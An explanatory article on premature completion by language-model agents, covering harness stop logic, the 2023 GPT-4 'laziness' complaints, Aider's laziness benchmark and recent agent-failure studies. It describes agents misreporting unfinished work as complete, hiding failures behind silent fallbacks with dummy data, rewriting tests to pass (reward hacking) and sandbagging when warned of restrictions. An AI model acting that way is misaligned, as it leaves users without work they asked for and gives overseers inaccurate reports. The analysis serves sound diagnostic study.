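# Premature completion, laziness and placeholder work by language-model agents

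## What does it look like when an agent stops too early?

A language-model agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, together with software that lets it run commands, edit files or search the web. It works through many steps without a person approving each one. Agents sometimes end a task before it is done. They leave a comment where a function should be, announce a next step and never take it, or deliver only three of five parts. Users call this laziness, a word that describes the behavior they see, not the motive. The more exact term is premature completion, which means ending a task while requested work that the agent could have done is still undone.

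To apply that definition, you need to know whether the agent stopped and whether it could have continued. Whether it truthfully reported what it left undone is a separate question, because an agent can quit halfway and admit it. People commonly confuse these three questions, mostly because they often read only the final message.

### The loop and the stop signal

An LLM produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It cannot open a file by itself. It can write a tool call, a bit of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, and a second program called the harness does the rest. The cycle runs like this:

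1. The user sends a task.
2. The model writes a reply, with or without a tool call in it.
3. If there is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and goes back to step 2.
4. If there is none, the turn ends. The harness then either treats the work as finished or sends another message and starts a new turn.

The test in step 4 can be very crude. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for developers who build on one of the company's Claude models, includes a sample agent that summarises two files. Each model reply comes with a "stop reason", and the sample exits its loop whenever that reason is anything other than a tool call. It doesn't check whether the summary covers both files. That's fine for a demonstration, but the loop ends the same way whether the reply is a finished answer, a progress note, a refusal or text cut off by the length limit.

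Other harnesses have stricter rules for ending a run. Some give the model a "finish" tool and wait for the model to call it. In *harn-vm 0.6.1*, a small open-source harness, a reply without a tool call ends the run unless the developer has switched on a persistent mode. In that mode, such a reply ends the run only if it contains an agreed finishing marker. Otherwise the harness adds a message prompting the model to continue, and after too many of these replies in a row it marks the run as stuck. A harness can also block a turn from ending until a script passes, an option that Anthropic's *Best practices* describes for its coding agent, Claude Code.

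A model ends its turn by generating a special token. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including this one. It bases those probabilities only on the text so far, including the request, tool results and its own notes, and does not check the project folder at that moment. Training makes the end token likely after text that usually closes a turn, such as a tidy summary of results, even if work remains. A well-trained model also learns to make the token unlikely while the request is plainly unmet, but it can learn this imperfectly.

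Long tasks would suffer most from early stopping because they give the model more chances to stop. Suppose a run has *n* natural stopping points before the real end, and at each one the model has a probability *p* of wrongly ending its turn. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, a run with 10 such points gets through about 90% of the time, and a run with 200 gets through about 13% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real models don't have a constant *p*, but it shows how a flaw that goes unnoticed in short tasks can make most long ones end early.

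A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported in the forum thread *Agent ends turn after updateTodos only* that the agent had updated its to-do list and ended its turn without editing any files. The agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Telling it to finish the edits and verification in the same turn did not help. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, attributed the short turn to the model's behavior and ruled out a failure of Cursor's loop. This one report is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs, but it shows that an agent can end its turn with the work unfinished.

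### One task, five bad endings

Suppose a developer leaves an agent running overnight to migrate five endpoints to a new version of an API and update their tests. An endpoint is an address at which a web service accepts one kind of request. The five here are `/users`, `/orders`, `/invoices`, `/search` and `/reports`. The job is done when all five run on the new version and the updated tests actually exercise them and pass.

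The agent may leave placeholders. Three endpoints contain working code, and `/search` contains this:

```python
def search(request):
    # TODO: migrate to v2
    pass
```

An agent that stops too early may leave a stub, a function that loads without an error but does nothing. A test that checks only whether the function exists will pass. Developers know this failure well enough that Anthropic, in its guide to prompting Claude Opus 5, lists finishing the whole task "rather than leaving stubs or placeholders" among the model's improvements. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and it doesn't include how often the model still leaves stubs.

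The file for `/search` might instead break off in the middle of a line because the reply has reached `max_tokens`, the developer's limit on its length. Anthropic warns in *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* that the model's thinking counts towards this limit even when the developer can't see it, so a limit that suited an older model with thinking switched off can cut replies short. This truncation leaves the same gap in the project as a placeholder does, but it isn't premature completion because the limit, rather than the model, ended the reply.

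An agent can also stop in the middle of a task. For example, it writes that it has migrated three endpoints and will next handle the remaining two and add the tests. Because the reply contains no tool call, the harness exits, and the developer finds the message in the morning. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, opens an article on Opus 5.5 with almost exactly this scene. The message is accurate except for its promise of further work, and developers usually get the agent to resume by typing "continue".

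In another case, the project folder is the same, with three endpoints done and two untouched, but the agent writes that the migration is complete. This is scope narrowing, which means treating a subset of the requirements as the whole task. The agent may have settled on three "core" endpoints while working. In its recommended prompt text for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells the model not to "quietly narrow" a request and adds that scaling the task down is the user's decision. The agent is also overclaiming when it reports three finished endpoints as five, so the report is at fault as well as the work.

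The worst outcome is a silent fallback, because all five endpoints seem to work. The new `/search` should query a new index, but the agent has the wrong address for it, so every query fails. The agent has also written an error handler that returns three sample results whenever a query fails, so the page still loads with results and the tests pass.

Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, reports this habit from his own use of Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. He had asked an agent to group the pages of a wiki by topic using the Louvain method, which finds clusters in a network. He writes that agents given such a job usually add a simpler path in case the method fails, such as sorting page names alphabetically, and a careless developer may not know which path produced the output. He finds this worst in prototypes, where people try out the result without reading the code and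 may benchmark a toy version of their idea. His account is one engineer's experience, and he gives no counts. He also doesn't distinguish premature completion, where the real path does not work and the fallback's dummy data hides that, from cases where the real path works and the fallback is just extra code nobody asked for.

### Four kinds of mid-task stop

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and in its prompting guide the company names the symptom directly: an unattended agent stops partway through a long task after reporting progress. ITHome summarises the guide's advice on such runs and gives four forms of the stop. Applied to the five endpoints, they look like this:

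- The agent writes a long summary and closes by announcing that it will do `/search` next, but makes no tool call.
- It offers to go on with `/search` if the user doesn't mind, and then waits for a user who is asleep.
- It lists decisions for the user to make, although by its own account none of them holds up the remaining endpoints.
- It pauses to sum up because the turn has grown long, or because it has just reached a milestone such as the third endpoint.

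ITHome also reports an accompanying rule that developers should treat a turn ending in text alone as a report, never as proof that the task is complete. The article is a paraphrase in Chinese, so Anthropic's exact wording may differ. The rule fits Anthropic's description of Fable 5.1, which sometimes ends a turn with "Next, I'll …" or asks "Shall I apply this?" about a step the original request already covered. Smaller models have the problem too. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists early stopping in long agent prompts among the topics of its guide to Claude Haiku 5.5.

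When an agent stops after a progress report, the model shares the fault with the harness. ITHome blames the harness. It argues that Opus 5.5 simply reports more often than its predecessor did, and that old harnesses end the run because they treat a message without a tool call as a sign that the work is finished. This is partly right, since a progress report is welcome when a person is at the keyboard, and Anthropic itself notes that stopping for a "go ahead" suits pair programming. But the same harness would have carried on if the model had put a tool call after its report, and the fix Anthropic offers for Fable 5.1 is prompt text aimed at the model's behaviour, with no change to the loop.

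An agent is sometimes right to stop. In its guidance for the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reserves pauses for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide. An agent has also done its job if it gives only suggestions to a developer who asked for suggestions on how to migrate `/search`, or only an assessment to one who is thinking out loud about a bug. Whoever writes the task is therefore partly responsible for making clear where the agent should stop. Osmani (2026), in *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, advises users to state what "done" looks like and when they want the model to stop and ask.

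### "Agentic laziness" and its neighbours

Developers of these models have adopted the users' word. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, which covers the model's training and safety tests, uses the term agentic "laziness" for models that quit a problem too soon, hand in partial answers or "cut corners on tasks". According to the card, training the model to know how much of its context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) it had used helped limit the problem, along with other, unnamed measures.

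This definition is broad. "Cut corners" could mean leaving a placeholder, adding a silent fallback or rigging a test, and an incomplete answer may come from a model that did all it could. Counting premature completions requires separating them from several similar failures, including reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the grader, meaning whatever scores the attempt) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Each of these failures can be illustrated with the five endpoints, and each has a check that helps to identify it.

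| Behaviour | A test case | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent tries `/search` again and again and never gets a query to run. | Give the same model `/search` alone, several times. Consistent failure points to a lack of ability. |
| Refusal | `/reports` processes samples of malicious code, and the model or a safety filter declines the work. | Read the stop reason and the reply. Swap in harmless data and see whether the work goes ahead. |
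| Truncation | The file for `/search` ends in the middle of a line. | Raise the token limit and run it again. |
| Justified question | Migrating `/invoices` means deleting customer records, and the agent asks first. | See whether only the user could settle the point, and whether the agent did everything that did not depend on the answer. |
| Reward hacking | The agent rewrites the tests so that they pass whatever the endpoints return. | Score the work with tests that the agent can neither see nor change. |
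| Sandbagging | The agent migrates all five endpoints in ordinary runs, but three when the prompt warns that a high score will lead to restrictions on the model. | Change the stated consequence, keep the task the same, and compare many runs. |

Some of these checks are easy. A harness can detect truncation and many refusals by reading the stop reason, but a refusal can be misleading. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety filters still block some harmless requests, and in those cases the filter ends the run before the model finishes work it was able and allowed to do.

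Inability is harder to judge because ability comes in degrees. If the model gets `/search` right in two of ten fresh attempts, it's unclear whether it could have done the work, so anyone counting premature completions has to pick a threshold. A fresh attempt is also easier than the original, in which the agent had hours of history in its context by the time it reached the fourth endpoint. Success on a fresh attempt shows that the model has the skill, but doesn't quite prove that the agent would have succeeded from where it stopped.

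Reward hacking can overlap with stopping early. An empty `/search` function that passes a weak test, for example, is unfinished work that gets full marks. A reward hack by definition earns marks that the work does not deserve, whereas an agent that simply stops early often loses marks under a decent grader.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, needs the most evidence. An agent that writes only three of five requested endpoints may equally well have predicted the stopping point wrongly, misread the request or held back on purpose, and the transcript of one run will rarely show which. Evidence for sandbagging begins only when the amount of unfinished work changes with the stakes.

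## Did GPT-4 become lazy in late 2023?

"Lazy" became a common complaint about language models in November 2023, before most people had used an agent. The complaints were about OpenAI's GPT-4, and most came from people using it in ChatGPT, where it did its work in single replies. These users reported placeholders, half-done jobs, and replies that told them how to do the work themselves.

### From November to February

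One user asked ChatGPT to turn some data into a table. It wrote the first three lines and left the rest to him, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Accuse OpenAI Of Nerfing The AI Bot*. Another asked it to fill in a CSV file (a table stored as plain text) with 15 entries and 8 columns, and it replied that this was too much data. A table of 120 cells fits easily into one GPT-4 reply, so ChatGPT could probably have completed it.

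The complaints about code were similar. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the startup founder Matthew Wensing asked for roughly 50 lines and got a few examples to use as a template. The app developer Nick Dobos asked for the game Pong and got code with placeholders and to-dos, which kept coming back after he told ChatGPT to leave them out. Digital Trends describes his case and that of Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who compared new sessions with one he had run in July. GPT-4 could still work out how to fix Mollick's code, but now it explained the fix without making it. His before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence than most of the complaints, though it comes from only one person.

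Matsakis reported that two OpenAI employees publicly blamed a known software bug for at least some of the trouble. She also pointed out that shorter answers would save OpenAI money while it lacked computing capacity, but she found no evidence that the company had shortened them on purpose.

On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) said through ChatGPT's account on X that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier", had not updated the model since 11 November, and had not intended the change. In further posts, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduces, the company denied that the model had changed itself. It said that a model can do worse on only some prompts, and that customers and staff may take a long time to notice.

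OpenAI also explained why it couldn't predict such changes. Training a chat model "is not a clean industrial process", it wrote in a post quoted by CIO Dive, and two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in style, in what they refuse and in their test scores. Before a release, the company runs offline tests and A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. Both kinds of test may miss a fault that affects only a few kinds of request. Suppose a new model is slightly better at 98 kinds of request out of 100 and much worse at the other two. Its average score can still go up, so it passes, even though it is much worse for people whose work consists of those two kinds of request.

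The first announced fix came on 25 January 2024. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) introduced a new preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the faster and cheaper GPT-4 released in November 2023. OpenAI said the new version was more thorough at tasks like code generation and "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", but gave no measurements and did not explain what had caused the problem. The announcement covered the API, which developers use to call the models from their own programs. Nield, in *Has ChatGPT been getting a little lazy for you?*, warned that people paying for GPT-4 in ChatGPT might still notice problems.

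On 4 February, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman joked on X that GPT-4 had been slow to keep its new year's resolutions, and said it should now be "much less lazy". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be 'much less lazy' in future* noted that it wasn't clear how OpenAI had tackled the problem. Nagpaul's (2024) *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'* also attributes the December posts to Altman, but they came from the ChatGPT account.

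### How an unchanged model can seem to change

OpenAI said in December that it had not changed the model since 11 November, which does not rule out an earlier change. Most of the reported complaints date from the second half of November, when users were comparing the answers they got with what they remembered from the summer or autumn. Both OpenAI and the users could therefore be right, if the version in place by 11 November was more prone to partial answers than the one before it.

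GPT-4 Turbo was new that month, and users moved to it gradually. OpenAI reported in January that over 70% of requests from its GPT-4 API customers had moved to Turbo since its release. A developer who switched in December would have noticed any change in quality then, regardless of when the model was released. *The Decoder*'s "OpenAI looks into complaints about 'lazy' ChatGPT with GPT-4" takes the company's statement to be about Turbo, and adds that people had made similar complaints in the summer, when OpenAI replaced the March version of GPT-4 with the June one.

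The product around a model can change too. ChatGPT puts hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. Adding a request for brevity to these instructions will shorten answers without any change to the model. Mollick observed that ChatGPT on mobile phones used a different prompt style, which produced shorter replies. In June 2023, Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI said that models in the API do not change without notice. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) pointed out that this did not cover ChatGPT, which he suspected got updates far more often. Complaints about Claude Code in 2026 again raised the question of whether the model or the product had changed.

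Users' requests can also change. Someone who asked for ten-line functions in spring may be pasting in whole files by November, and longer requests give a model more to leave out. When users complained that summer, Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, suggested that heavy users may come to feel that answers are getting worse when they aren't.

People share replies that cut corners and rarely post complete ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-4 cut corners in 1% of replies and a million people each asked it for code once on the same day. About 10,000 of them would have a screenshot to share. Once "lazy" was a topic on X, the number of posted examples could have grown very fast even if the rate hadn't risen.

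Not every explanation fits every report. For instance, selective posting doesn't easily explain Mollick's comparison with July, but a new model or a new system prompt would explain it equally well.

A model's behaviour can also change without any loss of ability. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* makes this distinction, but adds that users can hardly tell the two apart, since a prompt that used to work stops working either way. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley caused alarm that summer when they reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But they had tested it only on prime numbers, as *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* explains. A model that switched its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime" would show the same drop without getting worse at arithmetic. When the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan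 and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that weren't prime, the models did far better.

### The winter break hypothesis

Someone who replied to OpenAI's December post wondered whether language models get seasonal depression. The serious version of this idea is that models may imitate a seasonal pattern in the human text they learn from. People may write less, or less carefully, in December, and a model may do the same if its system prompt contains a December date.

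Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested this through the API. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. In the results Willison quotes, the 477 completions for May had a mean length of 4,298 and the 477 for December had a mean length of 4,086, with a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the month had no effect.

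The design was sensible because it kept the model and task the same and changed only the date. But CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the result. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a debate about the prompts, the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words) and the need for more reproducible experiments.

A failed replication counts against Lynch only if it was large enough to detect the effect he reported. His figures allow a rough calculation of how many completions that takes. Let *d* be the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the lengths. His p-value corresponds to a *t* statistic of about 5.2, so with *n* = 477 per month:

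*d* = *t* × √(2/*n*) ≈ 0.335

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual threshold (a p-value below 0.05), a study needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 140

completions per month. With 50 the chance is below 40%, so a replication of that size would miss a real effect more often than it found it. And 140 is the optimistic number, because the first published estimate of an effect is often too high.

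Matei Zaharia, a Berkeley computer scientist, told CIO Dive that December text in the training data might well be less detailed, but that the effect was small and could be due to chance. Lynch's p-value makes random sampling variation an unlikely explanation. A likelier problem is that Lynch tested only one task and two months. Any small change to a prompt, including replacing "May" with "December", can slightly shift the average length of the answers. Running more completions of the same task wouldn't solve this problem. Showing that the season matters would require testing all twelve months on many different tasks and finding shorter answers for the winter months on most of them.

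Even if the effect is real, it doesn't explain much. Lynch found that answers were about 5% shorter, but shorter code can still be complete. The complaints were about tables with most of the rows missing. They also began in November, and Tom's Guide noted that GPT-4 didn't recover immediately in January.

### Aider's laziness benchmark

The best measurements from this period come from Aider, an open-source command-line tool for editing code with language models. Its developer noticed that GPT-4 Turbo was lazy on only two or three of the 133 short Python exercises in his usual benchmark, the ones with the most code. So he built a harder test from large files and described it in *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*.

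A script searched nine popular Python projects and found 89 long methods (functions that belong to a class) that could just as well stand alone. In each task, the model has to move one of these methods out of its class, keep its name and update the calls to it. This takes little skill and a lot of copying, which makes it a good way to provoke placeholders.

An automatic check then looks at four things:

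- The file is still valid Python.
- The function now exists outside the class.
- The new function has about as many syntax-tree nodes as the old method. A syntax tree is the structure that Python builds from code, and it ignores comments, so a body that consists of "include original method body" has almost no nodes.
- The class is still there, and has shrunk by about the size of the method.

Aider separately counted the tasks in which the model wrote such lazy comments. The developer calls the whole procedure a basic sanity check and doesn't claim it proves the refactoring correct.

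What he changed was the edit format, meaning the form in which the model writes down its changes. Aider's existing format asked for a block of the old code followed by a block to replace it. The new one was the unified diff, the standard way for programmers to show changes, with a minus sign before each deleted line and a plus sign before each added one:

```diff
@@ ... @@
-def search(request):
-    return query_v1(request)
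+def search(request):
+    return query_v2(request)
```

| Model | Search-and-replace blocks | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 26% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 20% | 61% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | better than November's | worse than November's |

With the November model, the number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4, hence the "3X" in the title. The developer suspects that a diff seems to encourage rigour because it reads like input for a program, while other formats leave room for the informal notes one writes to a person. The score rose by 41 points, or about 36 tasks, while the number of tasks with lazy comments fell by only 8, so most of the gain must have come from reducing other failures, such as edits that didn't apply cleanly or code that went missing without a comment. He also found that switching off aider's tolerance for badly formed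 diffs multiplied editing errors by nine on the older benchmark.

He also tried the remedies that users were sharing. One person had replied to OpenAI's December post that telling ChatGPT he had no fingers worked. Aider's version claimed that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatized by truncated code. It made the scores worse in both formats. Telling the model to be tireless and diligent didn't come close to working as well as the diffs either. CIO Dive mentions a user who got longer answers by promising a tip. Both results may be true, because a longer answer isn't necessarily a more complete one.

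The comparison between the June and November models is the most relevant to the complaints, and it is inconclusive. Their scores are close in both formats, but 28% of the files were too large for the June model to read. If it failed all of those, it passed about 82% of the tasks it could attempt with diffs, and aider doesn't report the November model's score on the same tasks. The June model may therefore have been clearly more thorough on files it could read.

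Aider reran its test when OpenAI released the January model. *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the model did worse than the November one with unified diffs. It did better with the older format, so OpenAI's description of it as more thorough isn't plainly false. *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) reports that the next release, in April, did worse, scoring 34% on the refactoring tasks, and calls it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo so far by a significant margin. Aider kept the November model as its default because it was the strongest of these models at coding.

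None of this can settle what happened in ChatGPT. Aider calls the models through the API with its own instructions, so a change to ChatGPT's system prompt would not affect its scores. The tasks are all of one type and in one programming language, so a model could do well on them and still refuse to fill in a CSV file. The benchmark also has no ChatGPT results from before November for comparison.

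### What OpenAI left unexplained

It is well established that in late 2023 GPT-4 often left out work it could have done. Aider measured this under controlled conditions, and OpenAI treated it as a fault to fix. It is less certain whether GPT-4 did this more often than in the summer. Given Mollick's comparison and OpenAI's response, I would be surprised if nothing had changed, but no public measurement shows by how much.

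OpenAI never said what had caused the problem, what the 11 November update contained, or how the bug its employees mentioned related to the rest of the complaints. It didn't publish its A/B tests, which could have shown whether users had to ask for the missing part more often after the switch to Turbo. It also didn't say what it had changed by February, when Altman announced the improvement.

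## How often do agents stop early now?

Aider's laziness benchmark counted placeholders in single replies from GPT-4. Two studies, from 2025 and 2026, report how often agents stop early on long tasks. The rates range from 0% of runs to nearly all of them, depending on the model and on what the researchers counted as stopping early.

### Building a library from a description

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long, Pu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents an empty folder and a written description of a Python library, and asked them to build the whole library. The researchers wrote the 104 descriptions from existing open-source projects of 300 to 120,000 lines. Each description averages about 18,800 tokens and covers every function that the project's own tests exercise. When an agent stopped, the researchers ran those tests, which it had never seen, and scored it by the share that passed. Nobody answered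 questions during the run, and there was no limit on the number of steps. Most of the models ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness with a "finish" tool.

The researchers sort incomplete runs into two categories. Early termination means that the agent called the finish tool in fewer than 100 "turns", and non-finish means that it never called the tool. A turn in this benchmark is one round of interaction, not everything an agent does before handing back control, so I'll call it a round. GPT-5 averaged 34 tool calls and 78 rounds per task, and the ratio is similar for the other models, so 100 rounds is only about 45 tool calls.

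| Model | Early termination | Non-finish | Finished after 100 rounds or more | Average rounds | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 4.8% | 70 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 2.1% | 78 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 98.1% | 181 | 37.0% |

The 100-round cut-off measures effort and does not directly measure what is missing. An agent that built a 300-line library perfectly in 60 rounds would count as stopping early, while one that gave up on a huge library after 120 rounds would not.

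In these results, few of the runs counted as early terminations can have been efficient successes. Qwen3-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, passed every test on just one of the 104 libraries, so at most one of its 51 early terminations was a complete success. But in some of the others, the agent may have attempted all the work and still failed. For example, an agent can write every function in the description, get several of them wrong and call finish at round 90. The cut-off doesn't show whether it could have fixed the errors.

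The opposite mistake, reading a low rate as a good result, matters more for Claude Sonnet 4, whose 0% shows only that it kept going for a long time. It called finish in 102 runs, but only five of its libraries passed every test, so in at least 97 runs it declared a library finished that still failed at least one test. It couldn't see the tests, and some of those failures were surely beyond its ability.

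When Ding and colleagues showed the tests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Claude Code, the number of libraries that passed all of them rose from 3 to 18. This suggests that the model could have completed more libraries with better information. Not all of the increase is work it had skipped, because tests also clarify points that a written description leaves vague.

The researchers also limited Sonnet 4.5 to different numbers of rounds. Its scores rose steadily as the limit went from 50 to 200, then levelled off. This gives the cut-off some support, since Sonnet 4.5 scored below its best with only 100 rounds. Another model might need fewer rounds, for instance because it writes more code in each call.

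### What "non-finish" means in practice

A run can end without the finish tool because the agent stops to wait for a user or because the session times out. The paper doesn't count these separately. For GPT-5, waiting is by far the more likely explanation, because its longest run lasted 165 rounds, fewer than Sonnet 4's average. The researchers describe GPT-5 setting up the structure of a project and asking whether to proceed. A developer would type "yes" within seconds, but nobody replies in the benchmark, so the run ends.

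One passage in the paper uses the 13.4% figure for runs in which GPT-5 stops and waits for confirmation, but by the paper's own definitions those runs belong under non-finish.

A non-finish run may also be complete, since an agent could write the last file, announce in plain text that it is done, and never call the tool that signals completion. GPT-5 averaged 78 rounds to DeepSeek-V3.1's 202 but had almost the same test score, so its short runs produced a fair amount of working code. The 84.5% is the share of runs in which GPT-5 failed to give the expected signal, and it doesn't measure how much work was left.

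A harness that automatically answered "continue" might have produced a much lower figure. Ding and colleagues argue that the harness matters little, because Sonnet 4.5's scores varied by no more than about one percentage point across three harnesses. But Sonnet 4.5 averaged 182 rounds without being prompted to continue, so its results don't show how much the harness matters for a model that keeps asking for permission.

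For Qwen3-Thinking, the researchers suggest that the model's reasoning leads it to treat work as checked when it isn't. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits one comparison in their data. Qwen3-Instruct, the version without extended reasoning, averaged 213 rounds, compared with 70 for Qwen3-Thinking, but passed only slightly more tests, at 17.9%.

### Early stopping in research tasks

The second study uses newer models and examines the work they produced. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks, mostly from recent scientific papers. In the 70 open-ended tasks, the agent gets the background and an unresolved question but no method, and has to complete six stages on its own: forming a hypothesis, searching the literature, running experiments, analysing the results, writing a report and reviewing it. The other 30 tasks have a numerical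 target to beat. Eight combinations of model and harness each tried every task once, with a four-hour limit, for a total of 800 runs.

An AI judge running on Claude Opus 5 then went through the logs, code, data and report from each run and matched the faults it found to a list of 45 failure patterns. The patterns fall into four groups, with these shares of all the faults:

- Claims that don't match the evidence, 31.0%.
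- Unsound methods and overclaiming, 33.5%.
- Shallow reasoning and failure to change course, 27.6%.
- Engineering faults, 7.9%.

Premature termination belongs to the third group. Fei and colleagues define it as giving up, or raising an exception, "at the first sign of execution friction". The judge found clear evidence of it in 129 runs (16.1%) and flagged it with reservations in another 108. Because the judge found about 16 faults in an average run, premature termination makes up only 1% of all faults and ranks 33rd of the 45 patterns. That 1% doesn't measure how often an agent will quit.

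| Model | Harness | Runs with premature termination, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Claude Code | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 17 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Code | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini | Codex | 44 |

GPT-5 mini accounts for a third of the cases, and without it the overall rate drops to about 12%. It was also the only model that ran in Codex, so the table can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. The six models that ran in Claude Code are easier to compare. With 100 runs each, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 12% for Sonnet 5 and 16% to 32% for Qwen3.7-Max. That difference is probably real, but the one between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 is noise.

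The clearest example of stopping early also came from Qwen3.7-Max. The prompt told it to work through all six stages, but after four turns and about 65 seconds it wrote "Stopping. I've completed Stage A (Ideation)", set out a hypothesis and said it was ready for the next instruction. It had run no experiments and written no results. Claude Sonnet 5, given the same task, simulated 400 farmers over 12 seasons and delivered a full paper, so nothing in the task forced an agent to stop at the hypothesis. The judge called that paper hollow because the agent's own assumptions guaranteed its main result.

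### Why 16% could be too low or too high

Some runs that ended in very similar ways were given other labels. In one, Qwen3.7-Max started a forecasting job in the background, promised to check the results, and asked what the user would like it to focus on next. The harness killed the job, and the agent delivered nothing. The judge classified this as a failure to interact with the environment. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 began training a model for a heart-imaging task and ended its turn, relying on a scheduled wake-up that never came. That run was classified as a delivery failure.

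GLM-5.2 also left a placeholder in its final submission. The field for the weakest point of its own report contains "To be filled in Stage F after re-reading report.md." The judge labeled this superficial self-review. An agent can also cut short one part of a task and complete the others. The study has a separate label for ending a literature search too soon, which the judge applied to 54.9% of runs.

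Adding these labels together wouldn't give a better total, because one run can have several of them, and "delivery failure" also covers cases such as a finished study whose results file is missing two pairs of brackets.

In the most common pattern, which is harder to classify, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and submitted the work anyway. This happened in 82.5% of runs. One agent found that a simple model of energy demand beat a neural network by 22.4%. It wrote in its review section that the network was "almost certainly broken" and the finding "uninterpretable", but left the 22.4% figure in the abstract. Retraining the network or adding a simple baseline would have easily fixed the problem.

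The prompt for the open-ended tasks asked agents to name the weakest point of their report and to hedge a weak conclusion, but it didn't ask them to go back and repair the study. An agent that wrote an honest review and stopped had arguably done that stage as requested, even if it appeared to quit with work undone and a good scientist would have done more. Counting all of these runs as premature completion would make the term too broad.

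The 16.1% figure may also be too high. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that limits on time and tokens may have contributed to premature termination, and they don't report how much of the budget was left when agents stopped. The prompt allowed an unfinished report if the agent was running low on turns or time, so the figure may count agents that stopped for this reason in their fourth hour together with agents that quit after a minute.

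The judge can also be wrong. Three experts labelled 50 of the runs, and the judge's overall agreement with them was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But at a rate of 16%, only about eight of those runs would be cases of premature termination, and the study gives no separate agreement figure for this pattern. It also treats the whole group of patterns that includes premature termination as less certain, because they require a judgement about the agent's reasoning.

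### Failures in multi-agent systems

For systems in which several LLM agents share a task, researchers often use another set of labels, MAST, which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories: specification issues (41.77% of failures), misalignment between agents (36.94%) and task verification (21.30%). These percentages don't measure how many runs fail. They also come from an analysis of a little over 200 runs, and may not hold for the larger MAST dataset of more than 1,600 that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes.

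Premature termination is one of the 14 modes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the labels to runs of its own agents and reports premature termination at 6.2%, half the 12.4% it reports for failing to recognise that a task is complete.

The 6.2% isn't comparable with the 16.1% for research agents, even though the two have nearly the same name. Fei and colleagues point out that MAST's labels come from records of conversations. Their own judge could open the files. An empty function in a file may not show up in a conversation record, particularly if the agent's messages describe the file as complete.

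### What Anthropic says about its models

Developers have far more data than any of these researchers, but Anthropic's public statements include no rates of early stopping. Its guide to Claude Opus 5 presents the absence of stubs as an improvement over Opus 4.8, which stopped prematurely in 7 of 100 runs in the research study. If Opus 4.8 stopped early at the same rate on coding tasks, even a successor that never did so would improve on it by only seven percentage points. Anthropic's claim may well be true, but a user who saw a large improvement would need another explanation for most of it.

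The same guide describes how Opus 5 can stop by accident. When thinking is turned off, the model occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the tool never runs and the turn ends normally. In a harness log, this would look much like an agent that announced its next step and quit, although the model did try to take the step.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* has a section headed "Rare cases of early stopping". It describes the same mid-task stops as the guide to Fable 5.1 and reports that they happen deep into long sessions.

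Whether early stopping is "rare" can depend on which sessions are counted. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of sessions are short and never stop early, while 5% of the long ones do. The rate across all sessions is 0.5%, which most people would call rare, but a team that uses the model only for overnight jobs would see early stopping in one job out of 20.

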